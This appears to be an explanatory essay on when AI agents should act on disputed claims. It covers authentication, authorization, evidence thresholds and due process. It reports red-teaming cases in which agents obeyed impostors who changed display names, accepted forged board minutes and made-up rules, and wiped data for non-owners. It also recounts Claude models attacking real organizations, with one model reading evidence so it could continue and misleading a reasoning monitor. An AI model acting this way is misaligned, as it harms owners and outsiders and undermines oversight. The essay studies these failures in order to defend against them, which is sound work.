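# When AI agents should act on disputed claims and when they should ask for evidence first

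## What a disputed claim asks of an agent

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can send an email, change a price or delete a file by calling tools, which are separate programs that each perform a specific task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, mostly uses "assistant" and keeps "agent" for more autonomous deployments. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent that runs a shop may spend weeks choosing stock, setting prices and writing to customers, with no person approving each step.

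AI agents learn much of what they need to know from what people tell them. A stranger may write that a product on sale infringes a trademark, someone in a chat channel may claim to own the account, or an employee may report that a colleague is stealing. The agent usually cannot check such claims firsthand, so it risks harming an innocent person if it acts on a false one, or letting harm continue while it waits for proof of a true one. Courts and online marketplaces have long had to decide when to act on an unproved claim and when to demand evidence first, and people who build agents now face the same decision.

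### Principals, instructions and claims

A principal is someone whose instructions the agent should follow. The word comes from the law of agency. *Operational Agency* (2026), a study of legal responsibility for AI systems, quotes the standard American definition, in which a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software does not consent in the legal sense, so the term applies only loosely to AI agents.

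An AI agent often has several principals at once, and they can disagree, so OpenAI ranks their instructions. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then the user's. Web pages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a principal delegates some to them. Anyone who isn't a principal but communicates with the agent or is affected by its actions is a third party.

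This ranking determines whose orders count, but not what the agent should believe. Suppose an agent sells mugs for a shop. "Cut the price by a tenth" is an instruction when it comes from the shop's owner. "The mugs arrived this morning" is information. "Those mugs copy my design, so take them down" is a claim, meaning an assertion of a right, authority or wrongdoing, made to get the agent to act. When a third party makes this claim, the request has no authority, but the assertion may still be true, and the owner would want to know.

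An agent that disregarded outsiders would do badly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent named Claudius, a version of the company's model Claude, under a second agent named Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Cash canceled the plan. The employee needed no rank to correct them, because the statement was true and anyone could look it up.

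Principals can also make mistaken claims. An owner may have the right to order an agent to drop a supplier and still be wrong that the supplier cheated. It helps to separate three checks: authentication establishes who someone is, authorization establishes what they may order, and verification establishes whether their claims are true. In an example from *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), an organization asks its agent to draft a brief about an event. Another agent offers to check the facts. It later calls itself the "verification coordinator", vouches for the brief and presses the first agent to publish at once. Even if the second agent is using its real identity and the brief is accurate, the organization has not given the approval needed to publish.

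In practice, too, an agent can pass one check and fail another. Boots found that agents met the standard for handling evidence in all 140 preliminary runs with one small model, but in 60 of those runs an agent requested an action that nobody had approved.

### Three kinds of claim

The person, company or agent that makes a claim is the claimant. The respondent is whoever loses something if the agent acts on it.

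A claim of right asserts that something belongs to the claimant or that the respondent is infringing it. Amazon has sued people it accuses of together submitting thousands of false copyright complaints to get other sellers' products removed from its store. In a later suit, it alleged that the defendants had used invalid trademarks to enter its brand-protection program and then file false infringement notices. A claimant can therefore have real paperwork without having the right it claims.

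Someone who claims authority is claiming the right to give the agent orders. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a test in which a person without the necessary authority asked an agent to perform privileged operations. The agent refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The same person then changed their display name to "Chris" and messaged the agent in a different channel. The agent accepted the name as proof and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and transfer administrator access.

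Claims of wrongdoing assert that someone has broken a law or a rule. In Anthropic's shop, an employee told the agent, Claudius, that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Anthropic reports that Claudius immediately sought remedies. It asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way of knowing who they were. It also tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

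One message can combine these kinds of claim. Forged minutes in which a company's board suspends its chief executive pending an investigation contain claims of both wrongdoing and authority. Separating the kinds is still useful because different evidence settles each one. Documents and the product itself usually settle claims of right. An agent can often test a claim of authority by contacting the supposed owner through a channel it already trusts. Accusations of wrongdoing may rest on what one witness saw, and they can damage a person's reputation even when no formal step follows.

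### The counterfeit lamp

In a fictional example, a shop's AI agent manages the listing for a lamp. Sales of the lamp are $2,000 a week at a profit margin of 25%, so it earns the shop $500 a week. A rival seller writes to the agent that the lamp is counterfeit and asks it to remove the listing. The removal would last three weeks.

Over those three weeks the shop would lose $6,000 in sales and $1,500 in profit. This assumes that sales stop completely, customers do not come back later to buy the lamp, and the shop avoids the cost of the lamps it does not sell.

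The rival is the claimant and a third party with no authority over the agent. The shop is both the agent's principal and the respondent. If the lamp were sold on a marketplace with many sellers, the marketplace would be the principal and the lamp's seller would be the respondent, with the same money at stake.

The agent has the rival's message, the listing and perhaps some invoices from the supplier, but not the lamp itself. The agent also can't infer much from the rival's motive. A competitor gains from the removal whether or not the claim is true, but someone in the same trade may also be best placed to recognize a fake.

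### Degrees of response

Presumptive action means acting as if a claim were true before anyone has checked it. The agent has a range of responses besides removing the lamp or leaving it alone.

| Response | What the agent does about the lamp | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Leaves the listing up and does not reply | Selling counterfeits indefinitely |
| Ask | Leaves the listing up and requests evidence from the rival and the owner | Selling counterfeits while it waits |
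| Hold | Keeps taking orders but ships nothing until someone has checked | Late deliveries and canceled orders |
| Act reversibly | Hides the listing but keeps its text, photographs and reviews | Losing sales for as long as the listing is down |
| Act for good | Deletes the listing and disposes of the stock | Losing the product even if the claim proves false |

Holding and acting reversibly while a check is under way are both interim measures, meaning limited steps that the agent can undo. Undoing a step may not undo its effects, however. The agent can restore a hidden listing in a moment, but that does not bring back the $1,500.

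OpenAI leans toward the middle of this range. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, its models should ask the user before taking any step that could cause harm or loss, and they should prefer actions that are easy to undo. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted and the model proposes archiving them instead. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. But OpenAI also warns that users who must confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of approving everything, so that asking for confirmation no longer protects them.

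### Due process

Due process is the opposite of presumptive action. Its five elements are telling the respondent about the claim, hearing an answer, deciding impartially on evidence, giving reasons, and allowing an appeal. For the lamp, the agent would forward the complaint to the owner, ask for the supplier's invoices, have someone with no stake in the outcome compare them with the rival's evidence, explain the result to both sides, and let the loser ask for a review.

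The idea comes from limits on government. *Operational Agency* summarizes the US Constitution as guaranteeing people "notice and a meaningful opportunity to be heard" before the government takes their life, liberty or property. Both the notice and the hearing depend on the respondent knowing enough to reply. In one case the study recounts, teachers received performance scores from a system whose method was secret. They could not check the calculation, so they would have had nothing to argue with at a hearing. A seller faces the same difficulty when an agent says only that "a complaint" has arrived.

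Reasons and appeals also depend on each other. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which considers how government bodies might use AI to explain their decisions, holds that an explanation should give the actual reasons, not a justification written afterwards to discourage appeals. It acknowledges that explanations by human officials can have the same flaw. It also suggests that the system explaining a decision could tell people what further evidence would strengthen their case and how to appeal. An agent could do this with almost no extra work.

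The constitutional guarantee does not bind a private shop, because a shop is not a government. The argument for borrowing the procedure anyway is the power that private decisions now have. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that automated decisions by companies can leave people with no notice and no chance to object, and that European law already lets people challenge some fully automated decisions that significantly affect their lives. Closing a seller's only account might have such an effect, though taking down one lamp listing may well not.

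Impartiality is the element an agent is least likely to supply on its own. The shop earns $500 a week from the lamp, and its agent probably has instructions to protect those earnings.

### Wrongful actions and missed claims

An agent takes a wrongful action when it acts on a false claim, and it misses a claim when it fails to act on a true one. Suppose someone tells an agent that a lamp listed by a shop is counterfeit. If the lamp is genuine and the agent removes the listing, the shop loses $1,500. If the lamp is counterfeit and the agent leaves the listing up, buyers receive fakes, the real manufacturer loses sales, and the shop may face legal trouble.

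Acting on false claims and failing to act on true ones are both common enough to matter. Amazon's lawsuits concern thousands of false complaints. Church (2023), in *Incorporating a Deposit Mechanism into the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, estimates that online counterfeiting caused more than $54 billion in harm in 2021.

Stricter demands for evidence generally reduce wrongful actions but increase missed claims. Michael P. Goodyear, a legal scholar who compared how online platforms handle trademark complaints, counted 39 different pieces of information they ask complainants for. Some platforms require a registered trademark, which stops some fraudulent complaints but also excludes some honest ones, because the law protects certain claimants who have no registration. The evidence threshold is the probability that a claim is true above which acting is better than not acting. It depends on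 how much harm each kind of error does.

Acting on a false claim is also easier to notice than failing to act on a true one. If an agent removes the listing for a genuine lamp, the seller will notice and complain, but a customer who buys a convincing fake may never find out. A developer who judges the agent only by complaints will therefore see most of its wrongful actions but few of the valid claims it failed to act on, and may train it to do too little.

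The law offers three models for dividing these burdens. Under notice and takedown, a host removes material first and hears objections later. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive includes safeguards such as human review of disputed blocking. Church proposes a deposit that a claimant would forfeit if the claim proved false.

### Why an agent differs from a human clerk

A clerk in a lamp shop could check a claim about a lamp by turning it over and looking for the maker's mark. An agent mostly sees text, where a fabricated rule looks much like a real one. When *The Wall Street Journal* let a version of Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom in late 2025, the machine had no sensors or door locks, and a person had to record what was inside. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) recounts that one journalist told the agent it was breaking a company rule,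 which the journalist had made up, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Every price then dropped to zero.

An agent also deals with many people at once, and they can keep trying. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the newsroom's agent, and one of them exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it announced a free-for-all. The same reporter later produced forged board minutes suspending the authority of Seymour Cash, the supervising agent. Claudius flagged the minutes as an apparent fraud, and Cash rightly demanded that one of four named colleagues confirm the meeting. After more discussion between the two agents, Cash accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the accumulating messages may have made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals and rules. Newer models have replaced the ones in these shops,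 so the episodes are better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they happen now.

Scale matters most when many agents can repeat the same error. If a certain wording deceives one agent, it will probably deceive copies of that agent in other shops, and a dishonest claimant can send it to all of them in an afternoon. When a human clerk falls for a forged letter, a colleague may still catch the next one. Adding a supervisor built on the same model may not help much. In Anthropic's own shop, the supervising agent, Cash, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and Anthropic observed that Cash and the agent it supervised shared many of the same blind spots.

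Uniformity also has an advantage, because good procedures spread as easily as bad habits. An agent can write to both sides of a dispute within seconds, at any hour, and ask every claimant for the same evidence, so hearing both sides takes it far less time and effort than it takes a human office. Anthropic found that one of the changes that helped Claudius most was forcing it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

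## Checking who is asking and what they may order

Some claims are about the speaker, such as "I own this account." An agent that believes this claim may then do whatever the person asks. An impostor who passes as the owner of the lamp shop can get the listing taken down without showing that the lamp is counterfeit, because an owner can remove a listing for any reason. An agent therefore has to settle claims of authority before most others.

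### Three tests of a speaker

Suppose the lamp shop's warehouse manager logs in with her own account. She says the manufacturer has confirmed the lamps are fakes and tells the agent to refund everyone who bought one in the past year. At $2,000 a week, the refunds would total about $104,000.

Her login confirms who she is. According to the shop's records, she may correct stock counts, but only the owner may approve refunds, so she is authenticated but not authorized to order them. The agent should forward her message to the owner without paying any refunds. If the owner approves them, the agent has a valid order, but both of them have only the manager's word about the lamps. A good agent would mention this before paying, because the owner may be about to refund $104,000 for genuine goods.

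Each test needs its own evidence, and the usual mistake is to let evidence for one stand in for another.

| Test | Evidence that can settle it | What does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication: who is this? | A logged-in session, a permanent account number, a reply through a contact the agent already had | A display name, a confident tone, inside knowledge of the business |
| Authorization: may they order this? | The principal's own record of what each person may order | Proof of identity, or an earlier agreement to help with something else |
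| Verification: is it true? | Documents, inspection, sources independent of the speaker | Rank, or the right to give orders |

Boots measured how readily an agent confuses these questions. In 1,260 simulated episodes, agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, prepared short briefs with help from other agents. The test software had already confirmed the helpers' identities, but some helpers had instructions to mislead. Boots compared pairs of messages that differed in one clause, keeping the evidence and the user's permissions the same.

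Adding a claim to hold an official role made no difference. With or without the claim, the agent never marked a figure as verified when the supporting record was missing, and it requested a release in all 60 cases where the user had not approved one. Because these rates were already at 0% and 100% without the claim, the results don't show that claims of rank are harmless. But reminding the agent of an earlier, narrower agreement raised requests for unapproved actions from 43% to 97%. The agent's final account of the facts was correct in both conditions, so a developer who tests only accuracy would miss this failure.

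### How OpenAI assigns authority

A language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text, so it needs a way to tell an order from a quoted order. OpenAI bases a message's authority on the channel through which it arrives. The application assigns each message a role, such as system, developer, user or tool, from outside the model, so typing "I am the developer" doesn't change a user's role.

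Attachments and images, like quoted text and tool outputs, carry no authority of their own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model is sorting blog comments, and one comment advertises a digital coin and includes a note telling AI readers that it isn't spam. The model should still label the comment as spam. The note is part of what the model has to judge, and it may even be evidence against the comment.

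A principal can give authority to such material without saying so. When a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow the instruction file in the project folder, because the user presumably wants that. A stray file in the downloads folder deserves less trust, and a random web page deserves none. Between these cases, the agent has to use judgment. It should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could do serious damage. For the rest, it should make its best guess and tell the user that it guessed.

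A principal can also give others authority for only some purposes. In another example, a shop's developer lets customers' saved preferences change the style of the agent's replies but not their substance. The agent should therefore add the polite closing line a customer has requested but ignore the same customer's standing request for free shipping.

When a user tells an agent to follow a document, the document may no longer say what the user intended. OpenAI describes a user who asks an agent to apply the new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, which now includes directions to weaken account protection. The user is genuine and was entitled to delegate, but probably didn't intend the added directions, so the agent should describe them and wait for an answer before it changes anything. The same caution applies when a user pastes in a long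 text with an unexpected order near the end.

These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI updated on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new guidance on teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and being clear about a model's capabilities. They list no change to the levels of authority, but they mention a few other small changes without describing them.

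Ranking by channel can identify the channel a message came through, but not the person who sent it. If a stranger picks up an unlocked phone, the stranger's messages arrive as the user's. OpenAI acknowledges that a model in someone else's application cannot determine whether a separate end user exists. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet, so experiments are needed to show how agents actually respond to strangers' orders.

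### What agents did when strangers gave orders

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 report, describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to make live agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 as their model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a shared chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its operating instructions. Each also had an owner, who controlled its setup. Everyone else, including most of the researchers who wrote to it, was a non-owner.

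The agents carried out most of what non-owners asked, refusing mainly when a request looked suspicious. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when someone asked for it directly, but handed over the whole email that contained it. A third became suspicious of a request to arrange a meeting with its owner and refused, but still disclosed the owner's private email address. These agents seem to have judged requests by how harmful they sounded and given little weight to who was making them.

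In another case, a non-owner asked an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so it suggested the drastic option of resetting its whole email setup. It asked her twice to confirm, and she did both times. Ash then wiped its local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand, but the email remained on the provider's server. OpenAI's advice to seek confirmation before a high-stakes step would not have helped here, because Ash did seek it, from someone who had no right to give it. An agent also needs to know whether the person confirming has the authority to do so.

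An impostor first tried to pass as Ash's owner, Chris, by changing display names within the original channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had stayed the same and refused. The trick worked only in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can make the same check everywhere, but they add that many places where agents work offer no such ID.

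Ash also let a non-owner help write rules for the chat server, in a document the non-owner could keep editing. Ash later removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Reviewing a document once gives little protection if an outsider can change it afterwards.

The agents got some things right. They refused to help forge an email, and one flagged another's compliance with a researcher as manipulation. The two then worked out a joint safety policy. The researchers set out to show that certain failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. They also gave the agents unusually free access to the agents' own machines, with no restrictions on tool use. A commercial product might block many of these actions whatever the model decided.

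Agents can also create their own false evidence of identity. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested five models with a user who claimed to be one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to test the claim with its own questions. Claude declined because it had nothing reliable to compare the answers with. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama accepted detailed technical answers as proof, although the researchers had prepared those answers partly from public documentation. In those three cases, the same model wrote the questions, judged the answers and decided who the person was, without any supporting evidence from outside the conversation.

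The error had limited consequences within the experiment. When the researchers asked, Qwen and Mistral answered that being a developer brought no new access. Llama continued to refuse requests for secrets such as access keys. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is only their own description of their permissions, and the study did not observe any model using tools. Abbas and Xu see the danger in the next step, when an application saves "verified developer" to an agent's memory and the agent treats its own note as an established fact. They conclude that nothing a user or a model writes should be able to alter the record of who someone is. The study reports one outcome per model, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how common it is.

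Leong (2026) compared up to 46 models in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, first published in August and revised in October. Obedience to false claims of authority varied greatly with the model, the wording, the agent's standing instructions and the scoring method.

### An assistant that changed the locks

The same weakness has appeared in a consumer product. In spring 2026, Meta's support assistant linked new email addresses to accounts without confirming that whoever requested the change owned the account.

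Many services rely on an account's email address to decide who the owner is, and they send password resets and security warnings there. An impostor who gets the address changed can then pass later checks, while the real owner fails them. Approving this change for the wrong person therefore does more damage than a single wrong refund, because it corrupts the evidence the service would use to correct the mistake.

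The account holder is the respondent in such a case, and usually does not know that anyone has made a claim. An agent could write to the old address, explain that someone has asked to replace it, and wait before making the change. That gives the respondent notice and a chance to answer. It also delays honest users, and it works only if the account holder still receives messages at the old address.

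### When the principal is wrong

A genuine principal can mislead an agent too. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them in the prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the exercises.

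Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The prompts came from Anthropic, so authentication was not the problem. Anthropic could authorize attacks on practice machines, but not on companies that had never agreed to take part, and its false statement about the setting hid that limit from the models. Whether a principal has the authority to give an order can depend on facts the principal is mistaken about.

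Between July and September, Anthropic largely changed its mind about how much of the blame belongs to the false statement. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because in their written reasoning the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs of a real setting made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it had acted recklessly.

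Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's. It almost never tested this assumption. When Anthropic reran the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The original prompts did not list which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

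An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. That looks like the right response, but the model continued the attack in most reruns, so Anthropic suspects the good outcome was luck.

A false belief can also spread from an agent to its monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the setting was simulated and nobody was being harmed. In a later simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because, before acting, the newer models always stated that the setting was simulated, correctly in this case.

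OpenAI has a rule that its models should act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. This would help an agent that only suspects it is in a simulation. It might not have helped here, because a prompt that states the setting is simulated arguably counts as such an instruction.

An agent should still give a principal's statements more weight than a stranger's, because it would get little done if it doubted every description of its own task. But it must trust the principal less as contrary evidence builds up, especially when a mistake would harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk. The agent can then stop and report that the facts no longer match the briefing. This delays the principal, but it gives the only party who can correct the briefing a chance to do so.

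### What a signed credential can prove

Several of these failures would be harder to repeat if agents relied on digital signatures instead of a sender's name and manner. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. A delegation credential is a signed record of who is delegating, to which agent, for which actions and until when. Software outside the model can check this record before any tool runs, so the decision doesn't depend on how persuasive a message is.

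Much of the technology for these checks already exists. Abbas and Xu point to US government guidelines on digital identity and to OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one service limited access to another. They propose that an agent's memory store each role with its issuer, the strength of the proof and an expiry date, and that generated text be unable to create or upgrade the issuer or the strength of the proof. With such a record, an agent like Ash would have had no reason to accept the false Chris in a new channel, because changing a display name would not have let the impostor sign as the owner. The warehouse manager's credential would cover stock counts but not refunds.

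Leong tested a checker of this kind, placed outside the model. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, and across 1,350 trials no file outside a credential's scope was deleted. The checks follow fixed rules, so these results show that the software worked as designed but do not measure how it would fare against a determined attacker. In a smaller but more telling test, a party with a valid credential tried to get files within its permitted scope deleted, and succeeded in 31 of 42 trials. The checker could confirm that the credential covered those files, but not that the principal wanted them deleted.

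Signatures are even weaker as evidence about the world. If the rival seller signs the complaint about the lamp, the agent learns for certain that the rival wrote it, but nothing about whether the lamp is counterfeit. Signing Anthropic's prompts would not have corrected their false statement about the internet. Similarly, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill in the US Senate, could help to prove who delegated what to an agent, but not that a claim is true. A signature does identify a claim's author, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible if the claim turns out to be false.

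### Whether checking makes agents useless

An agent that demanded proof of identity from everyone would be no use to a shop. Customers would leave, colleagues would find ways around it, and the owner would probably soon switch off the checks.

Most messages need no identity check. A customer who asks about delivery times is not claiming any authority, and if someone reports a spelling mistake in a listing, the agent can look at the listing to confirm it. Authentication matters when an agent would do something for one person that it would refuse to do for another. Even then, software can usually authenticate the person once, at login, without involving the agent.

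A user can also approve many steps at once. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent replies with a single summary of the flights, the hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. The user's approval then covers a dozen steps. The agent needs further approval only to exceed those limits, and OpenAI requires it to ask even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest.

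Boots offers some direct evidence on how checking affects an agent's performance on honest tasks. When other agents tried to mislead the agent being tested, it requested unapproved actions in 47.5% of cases. Adding information about where each report came from raised this to 76%, which suggests that more detail about sources can distract an agent from whether an action is permitted. Boots then gave the agent the results of an automatic check of the evidence, along with instructions to check both the evidence and the scope of the user's approval, and unapproved requests fell to 15%. Performance on honest tasks dropped by no more than the five percentage points Boots had set in advance as acceptable. Those tasks included actions that the user had approved and wanted done, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

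The same experiments show that a low violation rate can be misleading. Under one condition, the agent made unapproved requests in only 4 of 60 episodes, so it would have looked like one of the safest versions if judged by violations alone. But it never commissioned the research and checking that the task required, and it marked unsupported claims as verified in 38 episodes.

These figures come from one small model on two kinds of fictional task, with the user's permissions written out in full. Few real offices keep such complete records. A shop owner may never have decided whether the warehouse manager can approve a $30 refund, so an agent that checks the record will find nothing and have to ask. The answer should go into the record so the agent doesn't have to ask again. The remaining 15% is also too high to leave to the model's judgment where serious harm is possible. In Boots's tests,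 separate software blocked every action the agent requested without the user's approval.

Strict checks are hardest on people who have honestly lost their proof. Someone whose phone was stolen, or whose old email provider has closed, may look exactly like a thief to a support agent. Refusing such people outright would guard against wrongful actions, but the agent would regularly reject valid claims. These people need a slower route, in which the agent freezes sensitive changes, tries every contact already on file, and hands the case to a person who can examine other evidence of ownership.

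## Deciding how much evidence an action needs

Once an agent knows who is making a claim and what that person is allowed to order, it still has to decide whether the claim is likely enough to be true. For the rival's complaint about the lamp, it can decide with a short calculation based on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do.

### The evidence threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, W the cost of a wrongful action and M the cost of a missed claim. An agent that acts makes a mistake only if the claim is false, which has probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost (the average over many such cases) of (1 − p)W. An agent that does nothing makes a mistake only if the claim is true, so doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when

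(1 − p)W < pM

Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), and dividing by W + M gives

p > W/(W + M)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold, which depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If acting on a false claim is nine times as bad as failing to act on a true one, it is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for criminal trials, where W is the harm of convicting an innocent person and M is the harm of acquitting a guilty one.

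For the lamp, W is the $1,500 in profit that the shop would lose over three weeks. Suppose M is $500, a rough allowance for the harm to buyers and the manufacturer and for the shop's legal risk over the same period. The threshold is then 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. If the agent has read the rival's message and the shop's invoices and puts p at 0.7, removing the lamp has an expected cost of 0.3 × $1,500 = $450, and leaving it up has an expected cost of 0.7 × $500 = $350. The agent should not remove the lamp, even though it thinks the lamp is probably counterfeit. US courts require similar confidence in some serious civil cases, where the standard is "clear and convincing evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading this standard as a probability of about 0.75 to 0.8.

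M is the least certain of these numbers. If the lamp's wiring might start a fire and the agent puts the cost of missing that at $28,500, the threshold falls to 0.05, and the rival's unsupported message may be reason enough to act. M also depends on whose losses the agent counts. A shop's agent could easily leave out the harm to buyers and the manufacturer, which would lower M and make the agent slower to act on complaints. The formula also leaves out the $1,500 the shop gives up when it correctly removes a counterfeit lamp, because the shop had no right to earn that money from fakes.

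Some legal systems keep the threshold fixed regardless of the stakes. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that criminal courts apply the same standard to war crimes and petty theft. *Burden of Proof*, a law article, compares the problem to medicine, where a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient weighs how likely the illness is against what the treatment would do to sick and healthy people. The medical approach seems better for an agent, whose actions range from asking a question to closing an account. But fixed standards are easier to predict and harder to bend, so a developer might set one threshold for each type of action in advance instead of letting the agent estimate W and M in every dispute.

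With a threshold of 0.75 and accurate probabilities, at most a quarter of an agent's removals should be mistakes, but as many as three quarters of the claims it rejects could be true. The actual numbers depend on how many strong and weak claims it receives, so the threshold does not mean that three claims in four will turn out as the agent expects.

### Where the probability comes from

When new evidence arrives, the agent should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose p is 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. The agent asks the owner for an invoice from the manufacturer, and the owner can't find one. If that is three times as likely when the lamp is counterfeit as when it is genuine, the odds rise to 7 to 1, a probability of 0.875, and the agent should now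 remove the lamp.

If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, p should not change. A confident tone should barely change p, because honest and dishonest claimants can both write confidently. Repetition can also mislead when the sources are not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras aimed at the same spot. If the first has filmed someone who merely looks like the defendant, the second has probably filmed the same person, so treating the recordings as independent exaggerates the evidence. An agent would make the same error if it treated five complaints as independent when one rival controls all the accounts that sent them.

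The legal scholar Laurence Tribe worried that numerical thresholds would lead jurors to see their task as mechanical and neglect its human side. Agents have a related problem, because a language model can produce "0.7" whether or not seven in ten such claims are true. But the formula can still be useful with rough numbers. An agent that can only place p between 0.4 and 0.7 still knows enough to leave the lamp up while it looks for more evidence.

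### What a check is worth

As a third option, the agent could send the lamp to an expert. A perfect, instant check would remove the risk of both mistakes, so it is worth the expected loss from the better of the other two options, which is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)W. At p = 0.7 these are $350 and $450, so the check is worth $350. If the expert charges $60, the shop should pay.

| Probability that the lamp is counterfeit | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of removing it | Value of a perfect check |
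|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $50 | $1,350 | $50 |
| 0.50 | $250 | $750 | $250 |
| 0.70 | $350 | $450 | $350 |
| 0.75 | $375 | $375 | $375 |
| 0.90 | $450 | $150 | $150 |
| 0.99 | $495 | $15 | $15 |

Checking a claim is most useful at the threshold, where the agent has no reason to prefer either option, and least useful when the agent is already nearly sure, because the result would rarely change its decision. An agent that demands the same proof for every claim therefore wastes much of its effort on easy cases.

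Delay makes a check less valuable. Suppose the expert takes a week, the listing stays up in the meantime, and the $500 of harm builds up evenly over three weeks. If the lamp is counterfeit, a third of the harm, about $167, happens before the answer arrives. The expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × $167, or about $117, which reduces the check's value to $233. If the expert took the full three weeks, the check would be worth nothing.

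The expert's mistakes also reduce the value of the check. If the expert answers instantly but is wrong one time in ten, whether the lamp is counterfeit or genuine, the agent still expects to lose $35 from missed claims and $45 from wrongful removals, so the check is worth $270. An expert who is wrong 45% of the time is no use here, because even a finding that the lamp is counterfeit would raise p only from 0.7 to about 0.74, which is still below the threshold. The agent would leave the lamp up whatever the expert found.

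An agent can test any request for evidence by considering whether the answer could change what it does. For example, if an agent is handling a complaint about a listing and no plausible invoice would persuade it to keep the listing, asking for one only delays the removal. Telling the owner about the complaint usually passes this test, because the message takes almost no effort and the owner may have documents that settle the matter within the hour.

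### How the rule changes the claims

The agent's policy can affect p, because p depends partly on who decides to complain, and people will complain more if complaining works. The calculation so far leaves this out and treats p as a fact about the lamp alone.

Suppose agents in many similar shops receive 100 counterfeit complaints a month, of which 70 are true. The agents start removing every listing on request. Rivals notice and send another 100 complaints a month, all false. Now only 70 of the 200 complaints are true, so p, the probability that a typical complaint is true, has fallen from 0.7 to 0.35. With the lamp's figures, the monthly cost of wrongful removals has risen from $45,000 to $195,000. These numbers are invented, but a lenient policy can attract false complaints, so a developer who measures p before launching one can badly overestimate it afterwards.

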